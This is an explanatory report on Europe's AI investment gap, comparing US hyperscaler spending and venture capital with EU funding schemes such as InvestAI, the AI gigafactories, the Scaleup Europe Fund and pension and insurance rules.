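The hyperscalers already needed data centres for online shops, search engines, social networks and office software, and three of them already rented out computing to others, so they had engineers and paying customers before demand for AI rose. A large European car maker could perhaps afford a very large data centre but would have little idea how to use it.

Many of those customers are European. Amazon holds 32% of the European cloud market, Microsoft 23% and Google 10%, according to Batista Cabanas and Heinz in *AI power play*. American providers have around 72% in total, and EU-based companies have less than 20%. An EU provider that wanted to build on the same scale would have to win customers from companies that offer a wider range of services, and it would start with much less revenue to borrow against.

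Stock markets show the same imbalance. The "Magnificent 7" (the four hyperscalers plus Apple, Nvidia and Tesla) make up roughly 40% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Lane compares them with the Dutch company ASML and the German software company SAP, the two large firms behind much of the rise in European technology shares. Together, ASML and SAP make up about 4% of the Euro Stoxx 600, an index of large European companies. Seven companies would be expected to outweigh two, but neither ASML nor SAP has a cloud business close to the size of Amazon's.

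A company's weight in a stock index is mostly a result of its success, because it reflects what investors expect the company to earn. A high valuation can also prolong that success, because the company can pay engineers and buy start-ups with its own shares. Staff at the European Central Bank estimated that share prices rose much more sharply in the United States than in the euro area in response to good news about AI, which they measured by increases in the proportion of patents that concern AI. American companies working on AI therefore find it easier to raise money when optimism spreads, and would presumably find it harder if it faded.

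### If EU companies had raised venture capital at the American rate

A simple calculation helps to separate the effect of venture capital from that of the hyperscalers. American AI companies received $194 billion of venture capital in 2025. If AI companies in the EU had received the same share of GDP, they would have raised the following amount, where 21 and 30.5 are EU and US GDP in trillions of dollars:

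194 × (21 / 30.5) ≈ $134 billion

They actually raised $15.8 billion, so the missing venture capital was about $118 billion. The four hyperscalers spent roughly that much between July and September 2025.

At that quarter's pace, the four companies' capital expenditure was about $456 billion a year. The same share of GDP in the EU would be about $314 billion. If the EU had no comparable spending of its own, which slightly exaggerates the gap, its shortfall in data-centre spending would be more than two and a half times its shortfall in venture capital.

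This result depends on counting everything the four companies buy worldwide. If three-quarters of the spending was for AI and 60% of that was in the United States, the $314 billion would shrink to about $141 billion, only a little more than the missing venture capital. Both percentages are guesses, though not extreme ones. The argument therefore accounts well for which companies spend the money, but much less well for where data centres are built.

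In 2026, American venture funding is no longer small beside the hyperscalers' budgets. By Atomico's count, American start-ups of all kinds raised $450 billion in the first nine months of the year, compared with the four hyperscalers' capital expenditure of $515 billion. The two sums partly overlap.

Part of the extra $118 billion in venture capital would have left Europe. If the EU companies had spent 60% of it on computing and American providers had kept their 72% share of the European market, about $51 billion would have gone to American cloud companies. The extra investment would have given the EU more AI developers, but it would also have helped pay for the hyperscalers' next data centres. The calculation also assumes that the EU had enough promising companies to absorb eight times as much money, which is disputed.

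### How the hyperscalers themselves began

Those who blame capital markets can reasonably reply that outside investors paid for the hyperscalers' growth when they were start-ups. Google raised $25 million from two venture capital firms in 1999 and listed on the stock market in 2004. Amazon listed in 1997 and did not make an annual profit until 2003, so shareholders and bondholders covered its losses for years. On this view, today's data-centre budgets result from venture capital invested a generation ago, and Europe lacks hyperscalers because it did not have enough patient investors at the time.

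Clark Parsons, who leads the European Startup Network, takes a similar view of the present. He told Batista Cabanas and Heinz that finance was the main hurdle for European AI companies. His network represents companies that want more funding, but many people with less at stake agree with him.

The history only partly supports this reply. European investors could have afforded the $25 million that Google raised in 1999. But Google also had a large home market with one main language, and stock-market investors willing to value a young internet company highly. After that it grew mostly by reinvesting its advertising profits. Early funding was necessary, but it cannot by itself explain why no European company followed the same path.

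Funding rounds have also grown. OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025 was 1,600 times as large as Google's in 1999. A search engine could survive a shortage of large funding rounds in the 1990s, but such a shortage may now stop a company from training a leading model. That makes venture capital more important for the next generation of AI companies than it was for the hyperscalers.

The two explanations also work on different timescales. Google took six years from its founding to its listing, and about two decades more to reach a quarterly budget of $51 billion. Even if the EU had fixed its venture capital market in 2023, it would still have no hyperscaler in 2026, though it might have several more companies like Mistral, one of which could become a hyperscaler in the 2040s.

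### InvestAI and the AI gigafactories

The EU's main public response is InvestAI, a plan meant to make up directly for the lack of data-centre builders. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced it in February 2025. The plan is to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including a new €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, 2025). The Commission uses "mobilise" to mean attracting money from others as well as spending it, so the €200 billion was never a public budget.

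A gigafactory is a very large data centre for training and running AI models. EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, sets the minimum size in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). A site must have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the most powerful of the EU's existing "AI factories", which are publicly supported computing centres.

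The EU opened the call for AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026, for up to seven sites. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four medium-sized sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each, so all seven would need at least 600,000 chips. Based on Carpinelli and colleagues' estimate of the cost of a 72-chip rack, including buildings and cooling, 600,000 chips would cost about $37.5 billion. The planned total of €30 billion, or about $33 billion, is close to that but about $4.5 billion short.

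The public money mostly buys computing time. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the EU and member states as an "anchor customer", a large buyer whose orders make a project less risky for everyone else. For example, a group of companies that wants to build a data centre in Poland may struggle to borrow €4 billion because nobody knows who will rent the chips. If governments promise to rent a good part of them, lenders can count on that income. This addresses a disadvantage that new European consortia face against Amazon and Microsoft, which already have customers when they build.

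EuroHPC JU expects the promise to attract more than €20 billion of private investment. EU and national funds would contribute up to €10 billion, according to *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Open Future puts the EU's firm commitment at only around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Most of the remaining public money has to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

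Member states disagree about how much of that budget should go to competitiveness, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, reports that the dispute has held up the gigafactories. The call was due to close on 12 November. EuroHPC JU kept a deadline of 3 December for one group of bids and moved the deadline for the other to 4 February 2027, to give governments time to complete their budget procedures and commit money. It planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected them to start operating within 18 months, so the first gigafactories are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028.

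In the third quarter of 2026, the four hyperscalers spent as much in about two weeks as the EU's entire AI gigafactory programme is expected to cost. Meta alone spent more that quarter than the EU hopes to raise for all seven sites. These comparisons slightly overstate the gap in AI spending, because the gigafactories are only for AI and the hyperscalers' budgets also cover other uses.

### The sums under discussion in November 2026

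EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November 2026 to discuss AI and support for Ukraine, according to the European Council's *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026). Afterwards von der Leyen said the EU needed €500 billion (about $551 billion) of investment.

Press reports differ on what the €500 billion would pay for. The Austrian magazine trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) links it to AI, including more computing power and leading European models. *Roundup* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes it as the minimum for "broader technological sovereignty". According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026), by the end of the month von der Leyen was including mining minerals for chips and supplying energy, and said most of the money would come from the private sector. The part for AI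 computing may therefore be much smaller than €500 billion.

The full sum is less than the four hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, it would come to about $138 billion a year, roughly a fifth of their expected 2026 spending.

The EU also aims to triple Europe's share of the world's AI computing to 15% by 2030, which implies a share of about 5% today. According to Batista Cabanas and Heinz, the United States controls 74% of high-end AI computing and has 17 times Europe's capacity, which would leave Europe with a little over 4%. Because the target is a share, the capacity Europe needs to reach it depends on how much others spend. If the world's capacity quadrupled by 2030, Europe's would have to grow twelvefold.

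On 25 November the Commission proposed a €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund that would buy stakes in European AI and quantum computing companies. As Stanciuc reported in *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (2026), it would make larger, riskier and longer-term investments than existing EU schemes. The fund is meant to prevent growing companies from leaving Europe for lack of money, so it addresses the shortage of venture capital more than the shortage of data centres. If it spent all its money on AI companies in one year, it would supply a little under half of the $118 billion they lacked in 2025.

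## Venture capital and the shortage of later-stage funding in Europe

Young European technology companies can usually raise their first few million euros. They have more trouble raising €50 million or €100 million once they have a product and need to expand. Most studies find that Europe's shortage of venture capital is at this later stage. The shortage can also harm companies that never reach this stage, because early investors depend on later ones for much of their profit.

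### How a venture fund works

A venture fund usually has a planned life of about ten years. Its investors, called limited partners, include insurers, endowments, pension funds, wealthy families and public bodies. They promise a fixed sum at the start and pay it in as the fund's manager, called the general partner, finds companies to back. The manager spends roughly the first half of the fund's life buying shares and the second half selling them, and passes the proceeds to the limited partners. Managers typically charge about 2% of the fund each year and keep a fifth of any profit.

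Companies raise venture capital in successive rounds. A seed round might pay for a first version of the product, a series A round for finding customers, and series B, C and D rounds for expansion. The company issues new shares each time, so earlier investors own a smaller part of it unless they buy more.

Most companies in a portfolio disappoint, and one or two have to make up for the rest. Suppose a fund puts €5 million into each of 20 companies. Twelve return nothing, seven return what the fund paid, and one returns €215 million:

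(12 × 0) + (7 × 5) + 215 = €250 million

Before fees, the fund has turned €100 million into €250 million. That is a return of about 9.6% a year if it bought everything on the first day and sold everything ten years later. Without its one big success, it would have got back €35 million.

The big success needed later funding rounds. If the fund paid €5 million for 20% of the company, and the company then sold a fifth of itself to new investors in each of three rounds, the fund's share fell to 20% × 0.8³, or about 10%. The company had to be worth about €2.1 billion for that share to sell for €215 million.

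Suppose nobody will lead the second of those later rounds. The company cannot pay for its expansion and accepts a competitor's offer of €250 million. The fund still owns 16% and receives €40 million, eight times what it paid. The founders may be happy with the sale, but the fund as a whole gets back only €75 million of its €100 million. Its limited partners have lost a quarter of their money and will hesitate to back the manager's next fund, which would also make seed investments.

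Early investors would do just as well if a foreign fund led the missing later-stage round. A shortage of large European funds hurts them only if foreign funding is unavailable, late or on worse terms.

### The number of large funds

Venture funds in the United States total about €930 billion, compared with roughly €150 billion in the EU. *Europe's venture capital gap and the financing of high-growth firms* (Baumann, Gati and colleagues, 2026), a study by European Central Bank staff, attributes the smaller size of EU funds partly to their having fewer pension funds and foundations as investors.

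Average fund size explains little of the sixfold difference. Baumann and colleagues cite figures for 2020 to 2025 from PitchBook, an American data company. American funds raised an average of €103 million each, compared with €73 million for funds in the EU and the UK. The number of funds differed more, with 7,433 in the US and 2,321 in the EU and the UK.

The averages also hide a shortage of very large funds. Fratto, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *The scale-up gap*, a study for the European Investment Bank, used PitchBook data to count the venture funds opened between 2013 and 2023:

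| Size of fund | United States | EU | US funds per EU fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 5,140 | 923 | 5.6 |
| $100–249 million | 1,112 | 297 | 3.7 |
| $250–499 million | 510 | 79 | 6.5 |
| $500–999 million | 269 | 25 | 10.8 |
| $1 billion or more | 137 | 11 | 12.5 |

The UK alone had 36 funds of $500 million or more, as many as the whole EU.

Large rounds need large funds because a fund has to spread its risk. A manager who wanted to hold 20 companies, as in the example above, and invest €50 million in each would need a €1 billion fund. A €250 million fund could make only five such investments. If each company had a one in 20 chance of becoming a big success, the chance of having no big success would be 36% for a fund with 20 companies and 77% for a fund with five. Later-stage companies are less risky than that, but few managers would put a fifth of their fund into one.

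### What companies raise as they grow

Baumann and colleagues studied deals from 2019 to 2024 and found that the funding gap between American and EU companies widened in later rounds. But they measured the gap in euros, and later rounds are bigger everywhere, so it would widen even if American companies raised the same multiple of what EU companies raised at every stage.

Other data suggest that the ratio of American to EU venture capital also rises in later rounds. Fratto and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which later-stage deals made up 84% of American venture capital and 71% of the EU's. If total American venture capital is six times the EU's, as they estimate, American companies raise about 3.3 times as much as EU companies in early rounds and 7.1 times as much in later ones.

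The number of EU companies relative to the United States also falls as valuations rise. Between 2021 and 2023, nearly 7,000 EU companies with venture funding completed deals at valuations below $50 million, more than half the American number. Between $50 million and $500 million, the EU had only 15% as many companies as the United States. Between $500 million and $10 billion, it had 178, about 12% of the American total of 1,496. Most of the drop therefore comes well before companies need rounds of several hundred million dollars. Part of it may arise because investors tend to value European companies lower, so the same business would reach each valuation level sooner in the United States.

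The best-known evidence comes from Fratto and colleagues' comparison of individual scale-ups. They followed 261 companies in the EU, 248 in San Francisco and 70 in London, all of which had completed at least one deal between 2013 and 2023 at a valuation of $500 million to $10 billion. Among companies at least ten years old, the average amount of capital raised was similar in all three places until the fifth year after founding. By the tenth year, the EU companies had raised 50% less than those in San Francisco. The gap remained after controlling for industry, founding year and market conditions. Within the EU, the shortfall ranged from 29% in Germany to 60% in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg combined.

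Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, still cited the 50% figure in August 2026, in *Panel remarks about the European economy*. The figure probably exaggerates the gap between the EU and the United States as a whole, because San Francisco is America's leading start-up centre. On the other hand, the sample leaves out companies that failed or sold themselves cheaply before reaching $500 million, which a lack of money would have hurt most. The ten-year comparison also covers companies founded by 2013, long before the boom in generative AI.

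The study found that EU companies with a foreign lead investor in the round that took them to $500 million had raised money no faster than those with an EU lead investor. If a lack of large funds were Europe's only obstacle, the companies that reached American investors should have raised money at closer to San Francisco's pace. But some of them may have met those investors only in that round, after years of relying on smaller European funds.

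The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) covers venture capital investment in AI companies from 2020 to 2025. EU investors supplied most of the money in EU AI start-ups' rounds of less than €10 million, but only 26% in deals above €25 million, a low threshold for a large deal in AI. Most of the rest came from the United States and the UK.

### When the lead investor is foreign

A lead investor examines the company, negotiates the price and terms, and usually invests the most. Less specialised investors then follow. In Fratto and colleagues' sample, 82% of EU companies had a foreign lead or sole investor in the deal that took them to a valuation of $500 million, compared with 80% of companies in London and 14% in San Francisco. London has more large funds than any EU city is likely to have, yet its companies relied on foreign investors almost as much. San Francisco is unusual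 because so many of the world's largest venture funds are American.

Foreign investors bring expertise as well as money. Tom Hussey runs the London office of Brighton Park Capital, a New York investment firm. He told Krudy, in *Sequoia's London Exit Not a Sign US Investors Are Souring on Europe*, that American funds have often seen similar trends at home first and can help start-ups enter the American market. Some founders also want investors willing to take more risk. Rory Blundell, chief executive of the AI software company Gravitee, said that European capital was plentiful but "not easily accessible for companies like ours".

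Gravitee began in France and moved to the United States in 2024. It raised $60 million the following year from investors including two American firms. The company may have moved to attract American investors, or to be near its customers.

Baumann and colleagues worry less about foreign investment itself than about how much of the benefit Europe keeps. American investors may make a company more likely to move its headquarters, senior managers or patents to the United States, or to list its shares there. The people who would have started or financed the next generation of companies may leave with the company.

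Sales to foreign companies have a similar effect. Foreign companies bought more than 60% of the acquired EU scale-ups in Fratto and colleagues' sample, compared with 13% of those in San Francisco. EU companies with a foreign lead investor were also more likely to end up with a foreign owner. The investor may not have caused the sale, since a company with mostly American customers would attract both foreign investors and foreign buyers.

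### How many companies leave

About 12% of the EU-founded scale-ups in the European Investment Bank's study relocated outside the EU, compared with 5% of American-founded ones that relocated outside the United States. The study counts opening a second headquarters as a relocation, and about half of all relocations were of this kind. If the same was true of those from the EU, only about 6% of EU-founded scale-ups moved their headquarters outright.

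The Draghi report found a much higher loss, with close to 30% of the unicorns founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 having moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States. A unicorn is a start-up valued at more than $1 billion, twice the minimum in the European Investment Bank's study.

The two percentages therefore describe different groups. Moving to America may raise a company's valuation above $1 billion, which would increase the share of movers among unicorns. The lower figure may also miss some departures, because Fratto and colleagues selected companies with legal headquarters in the EU, London or San Francisco. A company that had moved entirely from Berlin to New York would probably not appear. Neither percentage applies to ordinary start-ups, most of which never reach either valuation.

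The reasons for moving are mixed too. EU companies mostly left after their series A or B round, before they needed the largest sums, which is consistent with a search for later-stage investors. But their next round usually came a year or two after the move, so funding did not depend directly on relocating. Of the EU companies that relocated, 30% were acquired, about three-quarters of them in the same year they moved, so roughly a fifth of the departures may have been part of a takeover.

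Startup executives described the EU as fragmented, bureaucratic and averse to risk in a European Investment Bank study of relocation published in January 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Startup executives find European Union too fragmented, bureaucratic and risk-averse*. A larger venture fund would help only with the aversion to risk.

### Mistral's five rounds

Mistral raised €4.7 billion in two rounds a year apart and kept its base in France, which is evidence that Europe can finance a large AI company.

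| Date | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed, an American venture firm |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture firm |
| June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt | General Catalyst, an American venture firm |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung Electronics, the South Korean manufacturer |

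European investors usually fund a company's early rounds and American investors its later ones. At Mistral, however, American investors led from the beginning, and a European company did not lead a round until one exceeded €1 billion. Mistral also stayed in Paris rather than moving to the US with its American funding, and the French government's interest in having a national AI developer may have helped to keep it there.

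Investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion in the 2025 round and at more than €21 billion in the 2026 round (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Both figures are post-money valuations, which include the cash just raised. Subtracting the new €3 billion from €21 billion puts the company's value before the 2026 round at €18 billion, so its existing shares had gained about 54% in a year. The new investors received roughly 14% of the company.

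The two latest rounds show that a European company can raise billions, but they don't show that European venture funds can provide that much. ASML and Samsung are manufacturers with reasons other than financial return to back a supplier of AI models, and ASML is also a customer of Mistral. Few scale-ups can hope for such a backer. According to the Commission's study, established European companies supply 25% of all venture capital invested in the EU but only 15% of the venture capital for AI.

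Samsung's co-leads in Mistral's round were the American investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, a new fund with EU money. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists more than a dozen other participants, including BlackRock, Nvidia, the French public bank Bpifrance and the three American firms that led the early rounds. Mistral calls the round the largest share sale ever completed by a European technology company, but it was only about a twelfth of the $40 billion that OpenAI raised in 2025.

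Mistral also raised far more than any other EU AI company in 2025. The second-largest round went to the German defence company Helsing, which raised $695 million, about a third of what Mistral raised in September.

### The rise in AI funding in 2026

European start-ups had raised $58.7 billion in 2026 by November, according to PitchBook figures that Krudy reported. AI companies received 68% of it, or about $40 billion. Prosus counted $21.8 billion of venture capital for European AI in all of 2025, so AI funding seems to have nearly doubled, though the two databases may classify companies differently. Both totals include the UK.

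A promising AI company in Europe is therefore much more likely to raise a large round than it was when Fratto and colleagues collected their data, but the funding will probably come from America. PitchBook attributed 70% of the 2026 money to American firms. That share may be too high if PitchBook credited them with the full value of rounds they joined alongside Europeans, but it is not evidence that European funds have taken over the large deals. American funding also grew even faster.

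Private equity and venture capital firms based in the EU also increased their investment in local AI companies by 83.3% in 2025, to $6.8 billion (S&P Global, 2026). The number of deals fell from 438 to 392, so the average deal doubled from about $8.5 million to $17 million.

Much of that rise may come from Mistral. S&P Global treats a $750 million round for the American chip company Groq as an EU investment because a German firm took part, which suggests that it counts the full value of each round. If its $6.8 billion total includes all of Mistral's $1.99 billion, all other investment grew by about 30%. By the same method, EU firms invested $6.2 billion in American AI companies, nearly as much as at home.

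A few European managers are raising larger funds. The venture firm Plural raised €1 billion in November 2026, twice as much as in its previous fundraising, according to *Plural picks up €1bn for European deep tech* (Didymus, 2026). The firm split the money between two investment vehicles and plans to provide more follow-on funding for its fastest-growing companies.

A boom in foreign money can also end quickly. Venture investment in the EU grew by 44% in 2021, with more money coming from abroad, then fell by 17% in 2022. Investment in scale-ups rose less than investment in other companies in 2021 and fell more in 2022. The companies in Fratto and colleagues' sample raised venture capital about once a year on average, so many of them would need to raise money during even a short downturn.

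### The Kukies-Noyer report

*Financing Innovative Ventures in Europe* (Kukies and Noyer, 2026) puts venture investment at 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. It argues that European funds are too small to provide more than €100 million at a time or to support a company through several large rounds. In July 2025 the French and German finance ministers had asked Jörg Kukies, a former German finance minister, and Christian Noyer, a former governor of the Bank of France, how to improve later-stage funding. Kukies and Noyer held more than 50 interviews with investors, founders and officials before publishing the report in January 2026.

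Their five recommendations address different causes:

- Governments should expand pension schemes that invest their members' savings, to create more long-term capital.
- Other member states should copy France's Tibi and Germany's WIN schemes, in which governments press insurers and other institutions to put more money into venture and growth funds.
- Public investors should concentrate on later-stage funding.
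- The EU should create a "28th regime", an optional set of company rules valid in every member state, so that companies and their investors need not deal with 27 national systems.
- Stock exchanges and regulators should make European listings more attractive, which would give early investors another exit.

Tibi and WIN could work faster than pension reform because they draw on money that institutions already have. But they don't make the investments more profitable, and an insurer that loses money on its first venture fund may not invest in a second. The 28th regime, named "EU Inc.", was still a proposal in August 2026, and most of the other measures depend on national governments.

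### The Scaleup Europe Fund

The Scaleup Europe Fund comes closest to supplying the missing large rounds directly. The Swedish investment company EQT manages the fund, which has a target of €5 billion. The European Commission has promised €1 billion of that. In May, EQT (2026) named founding investors including the insurer Allianz, the Danish investment company Novo Holdings and APG, which invests for the Dutch pension fund ABP. ABP has committed €250 million (Didymus, 2026).

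The Commission completed the legal steps for the Scaleup Europe Fund on 4 August 2026, as it announced in *Scaleup Europe Fund to start making investments* (2026). A day later, EQT said the fund had co-led a €1 billion round for Iceye, a Finnish satellite company, according to Law360's *Debevoise Guides EQT On €1B European Satellite Biz Funding*. Mistral followed in September.

The fund plans to invest between €30 million and €300 million in each company, according to *Încep finanțările de câte 30-300 milioane EUR pentru companiile tech europene* (Zamfir, 2026), which is based on an interview with the chair of its investment committee. At an average of €150 million each, €5 billion would cover about 33 investments before fees. If the fund kept to its upper limit with Mistral, it supplied at most a tenth of that round. Its role as co-lead may matter more than its share of the money, because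 a well-informed investor can persuade others to join.

The Commission invests on the same terms as the private investors, according to the European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund*, so it does not absorb the first losses or accept a lower return. EQT therefore has good reason to choose companies that other investors also like, and both Iceye and Mistral could raise large sums elsewhere. The fund mainly changes who owns the shares in such companies. It would add more when a sound company needs €100 million and every interested European fund is too small to lead the investment. The Jacques Delors Centre's *One fund to scale them all* (2026) describes the fund as a bridge until Europe has more private venture capital. It urges the Commission to shape the fund's investment strategy, because the independent manager will choose the companies.

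A second scheme tries to create larger private funds. The European Investment Bank and six member states launched the European Tech Champions Initiative in 2023 with €3.85 billion to invest in venture funds that can back companies seeking more than €50 million. On 9 November 2026 the bank announced a successor worth more than €10 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026). Seven member states are committing about €2 billion of this. Fourteen institutions have made a looser promise, saying they intend to invest the other €8 billion or more in European scale-ups and innovation.

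If the Scaleup Europe Fund reached its target, the successor scheme delivered the full €10 billion, and all of this was new money for venture funds, the EU total would rise from about €150 billion to €165 billion. American funds would then be 5.6 times as large, compared with 6.2 times today. Adding the proposed €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund would reduce the ratio to about 4.3. Both projections assume that American funds stop growing.

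## How European savings are invested: pensions, banks and stock markets

European venture funds are small partly because the households and institutions that hold Europe's savings invest little in them. Savings are plentiful. Euro area households saved 15% of their disposable income in early 2025, and German, French and Dutch households around 19%, according to *Financial integration and structure in the euro area* (2026), a report by the European Central Bank (ECB). Households invested about 9% of their disposable income themselves, mostly in homes. Much of the rest of their savings went to banks, insurers, pension funds and investment funds, which invest little of it in young companies.

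### Household deposits

Cash and bank deposits make up 32% of euro area households' financial assets, compared with 11% in the United States. Shares in listed companies that households own directly make up 5%, compared with 31% in the United States. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference in behaviour. Another 38% of euro area households' assets is in investment funds, pensions and insurance policies, which also hold shares. The American percentage also rises whenever share prices do, even if households don't buy more shares.

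Europeans have earned less by saving cautiously. The ECB calculates that low-cost funds would have returned about 6% a year over the past decade, enough to turn €10,000 into €17,900. In an account paying 1%, the same sum would have grown to about €11,000. But avoiding losses can be rational, and someone who expects a good state pension has less need to own shares. Lack of knowledge also plays a part. In a 2023 EU survey, only 18% of people had a high level of financial literacy.

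European households have over €12 trillion in cash and deposits, about a third of their financial assets. If they held as small a share in deposits as Americans do, they would have roughly €4 trillion there. Lagarde (2026) estimated in *Turning size into scale* that they could then move up to €8 trillion into long-term investments, or more than €350 billion a year.

Households would mostly buy existing shares from other investors, so companies would not receive the full €8 trillion. Companies benefit when they issue new shares, or when stronger demand raises share prices and makes a later issue cheaper.

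Little of the annual €350 billion would reach AI start-ups either. If 3% of it went into venture funds, a share that American endowments treat as a minimum according to Prosus' *Europe*, start-ups of all kinds would receive €10.5 billion a year. That is about a tenth of the $118 billion by which funding for EU AI companies alone fell short of the American rate in 2025.

### State pensions and funded pensions

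Most European state pensions are pay-as-you-go, meaning today's workers pay today's pensioners. If a worker in Munich contributes €500 a month, the money soon goes to pensioners without being invested. A funded scheme would put the same €500 into shares, bonds and other assets. After 40 years at a return of 4% above inflation, it would hold about €570,000 for that worker. Since the worker won't need the money for decades, the scheme can lock up part of it in a ten-year venture fund.

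The United States, Canada, the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden have large funded schemes alongside their state pensions. Most EU countries rely far more on the state. Insurers and pension funds in the euro area held €12.9 trillion at the end of 2025. Insurers had over 70% of it, mainly in Germany, France and Italy, and Dutch pension funds had most of the rest.

Germany or Italy could not easily switch to the Dutch system, because workers would have to keep paying for current pensioners while saving for their own retirement. The Commission therefore presents funded pensions as an addition to state pensions. New schemes would take decades to build up large sums.

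### What pension funds and insurers may hold

EU law allows occupational pension funds to invest in start-ups. Under the "prudent person principle", managers must invest as a careful person would, in the interests of the scheme's members. The principle sets no percentage for venture capital, so managers must guess how much a regulator would accept. A manager who loses 2% of the fund on start-ups may have to defend the decision, while one who earns a poor return on government bonds probably won't. Baumann and colleagues suggest that clearer guidance would reduce this uncertainty.

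In 1979 the US Department of Labor clarified that a similar rule allowed pension funds to put some of their money into venture capital. The economists Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner found that pension funds supplied 15% of the money for new American venture funds in 1978 and more than half in 1986. Congress also cut the tax on capital gains in 1978, so the clarification may not explain the whole increase.

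Insurers face a more direct deterrent under Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers. The standard calculation assumes that unlisted shares could lose 49% of their value in a very bad year, so an insurer that buys €100 million of them may need up to €49 million of its own capital as a buffer, although spreading its investments reduces the amount. The calculation requires no capital against default on German or French government bonds. In 2024 the EU adopted a revision that makes it easier for insurers to qualify for a lower capital requirement on shares they hold for the long term.

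Prosus estimates that European pension funds and insurers have put only 0.12% of their assets into venture and growth capital, and that raising this to 3% would supply about €100 billion and close the late-stage gap "almost overnight". The amount looks too low, because the same increase on the €12.9 trillion held by these institutions in the euro area would come to about €370 billion. Prosus must have used a smaller total or counted only one year. The timing looks too optimistic, because institutions could make this shift only once. Spread over ten years, it would bring in €37 billion a year, about a third of EU AI companies' funding shortfall in 2025, and other start-ups would compete for the same money.

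### Who invests in venture funds

Few pension funds and foundations invest in European venture funds, and government bodies partly fill the gap. The ECB describes public institutions as the dominant investors in European venture capital. Derin (2026) finds that the European Investment Fund, part of the European Investment Bank Group, plays a key role. The paper also concludes that the scarcity of large institutional investors limits how much venture funds can offer scale-ups.

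Applying Prosus's figure of 0.12% to the €12.9 trillion held by euro area pension funds and insurers gives a rough estimate of about €15 billion in venture and growth capital. Even if all of it were in EU venture funds, it would be only a tenth of the roughly €150 billion in those funds.

Part of the problem is that European venture funds are too small for large investors. Suppose a pension fund with €500 billion wants to put 1% of it, or €5 billion, into venture capital, without supplying more than a tenth of any one venture fund. The average fund in the EU and the UK raises €73 million, so each commitment could be at most €7.3 million, and the pension fund would need nearly 700 of them. If it invested in American funds of $1 billion or more, about 55 commitments would be enough. Large investors therefore stay away from European venture funds, which keeps the funds small.

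Public money can help break this circle by making some venture funds big enough for pension funds to invest in. It is less suitable as a permanent replacement for pension money, because it depends on government budgets and usually comes with political aims, such as supporting companies in a particular country.

### The Netherlands and Sweden

The Netherlands has large pension funds but no clear advantage in funding AI companies, which suggests that a lack of pension money is not the main obstacle. Dutch occupational pension assets exceed 150% of the country's annual GDP. Yet by Stanford's count, Dutch AI companies raised less in 2025 than Swedish ones, which raised just under $1 billion. The Dutch total was less than 0.08% of GDP, no better than the share for Europe as a whole. Belgian AI companies raised about 0.17% of their country's GDP, although Belgium has much smaller pension funds.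 A single large deal can change such figures.

Dutch pension funds have little reason to favour Dutch start-ups. Their duty is to pay pensions, so they spread their money around the world. They also hold a lot of bonds, partly because they have long promised stable pensions. ABP, the largest fund, has more than €500 billion and has committed €250 million of it, about 0.05%, to the Scaleup Europe Fund.

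The comparison is less fair because pension money crosses borders. Dutch savings could in principle finance a company in Paris or Munich, and the benefit would then appear in the French or German figures. But American pension money also crosses borders, and it already reaches European companies through American venture funds.

AI companies in Sweden, which is in the EU but does not use the euro, raised about 0.15% of GDP in 2025, nearly twice the European rate but only a sixth of the American one. At a seminar described in Eurofi's *Innovation and medium to long term financing* (2026), an industry speaker attributed the Nordic countries' strength to many separate "pockets" of finance, including a Swedish state pension fund dedicated to unlisted shares. Denmark has a similar body. Swedes also have high financial literacy, investment accounts are popular, and many people own shares.

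It is hard to tell which of these differences matters most because Sweden has all of them at once. They also did not stop two of its biggest technology companies from listing in New York: the music service Spotify in 2018 and the payments company Klarna in 2025.

### Bank loans and private credit

Banks still provide about 70% of the credit that euro area companies receive from financial institutions. The share from other lenders, such as investment funds and insurers, rose from 27.2% in mid-2023 to 29.8% in late 2025.

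Banks have reason to avoid start-ups both because start-ups lack collateral and because banks can absorb only small losses relative to their assets. For example, a bank that finances €100 of assets with €92 of deposits and €8 of its owners' money would, after losing €8 on failed start-ups, have nothing left to protect depositors from the next loss. A venture fund could lose the same amount more safely because its investors have accepted the risk and cannot withdraw their money overnight.

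Established companies can issue bonds instead, but most young companies are too small to do so. Lane reports that bank lending to the sectors most active in AI has been growing more slowly, while the debt securities of the most active AI users grew by 13% in the year to January 2026.

Private credit funds lend money that investors have agreed to leave with them for several years, so they can hold loans that would be hard to sell. In the euro area, private equity and private credit funds together grew by about €180 billion between the end of 2022 and September 2025. But Lane describes euro area private credit as still very small and far below the American level. A European company that wanted to borrow for a data centre the way Meta did in Louisiana and Texas would find fewer such lenders at home.

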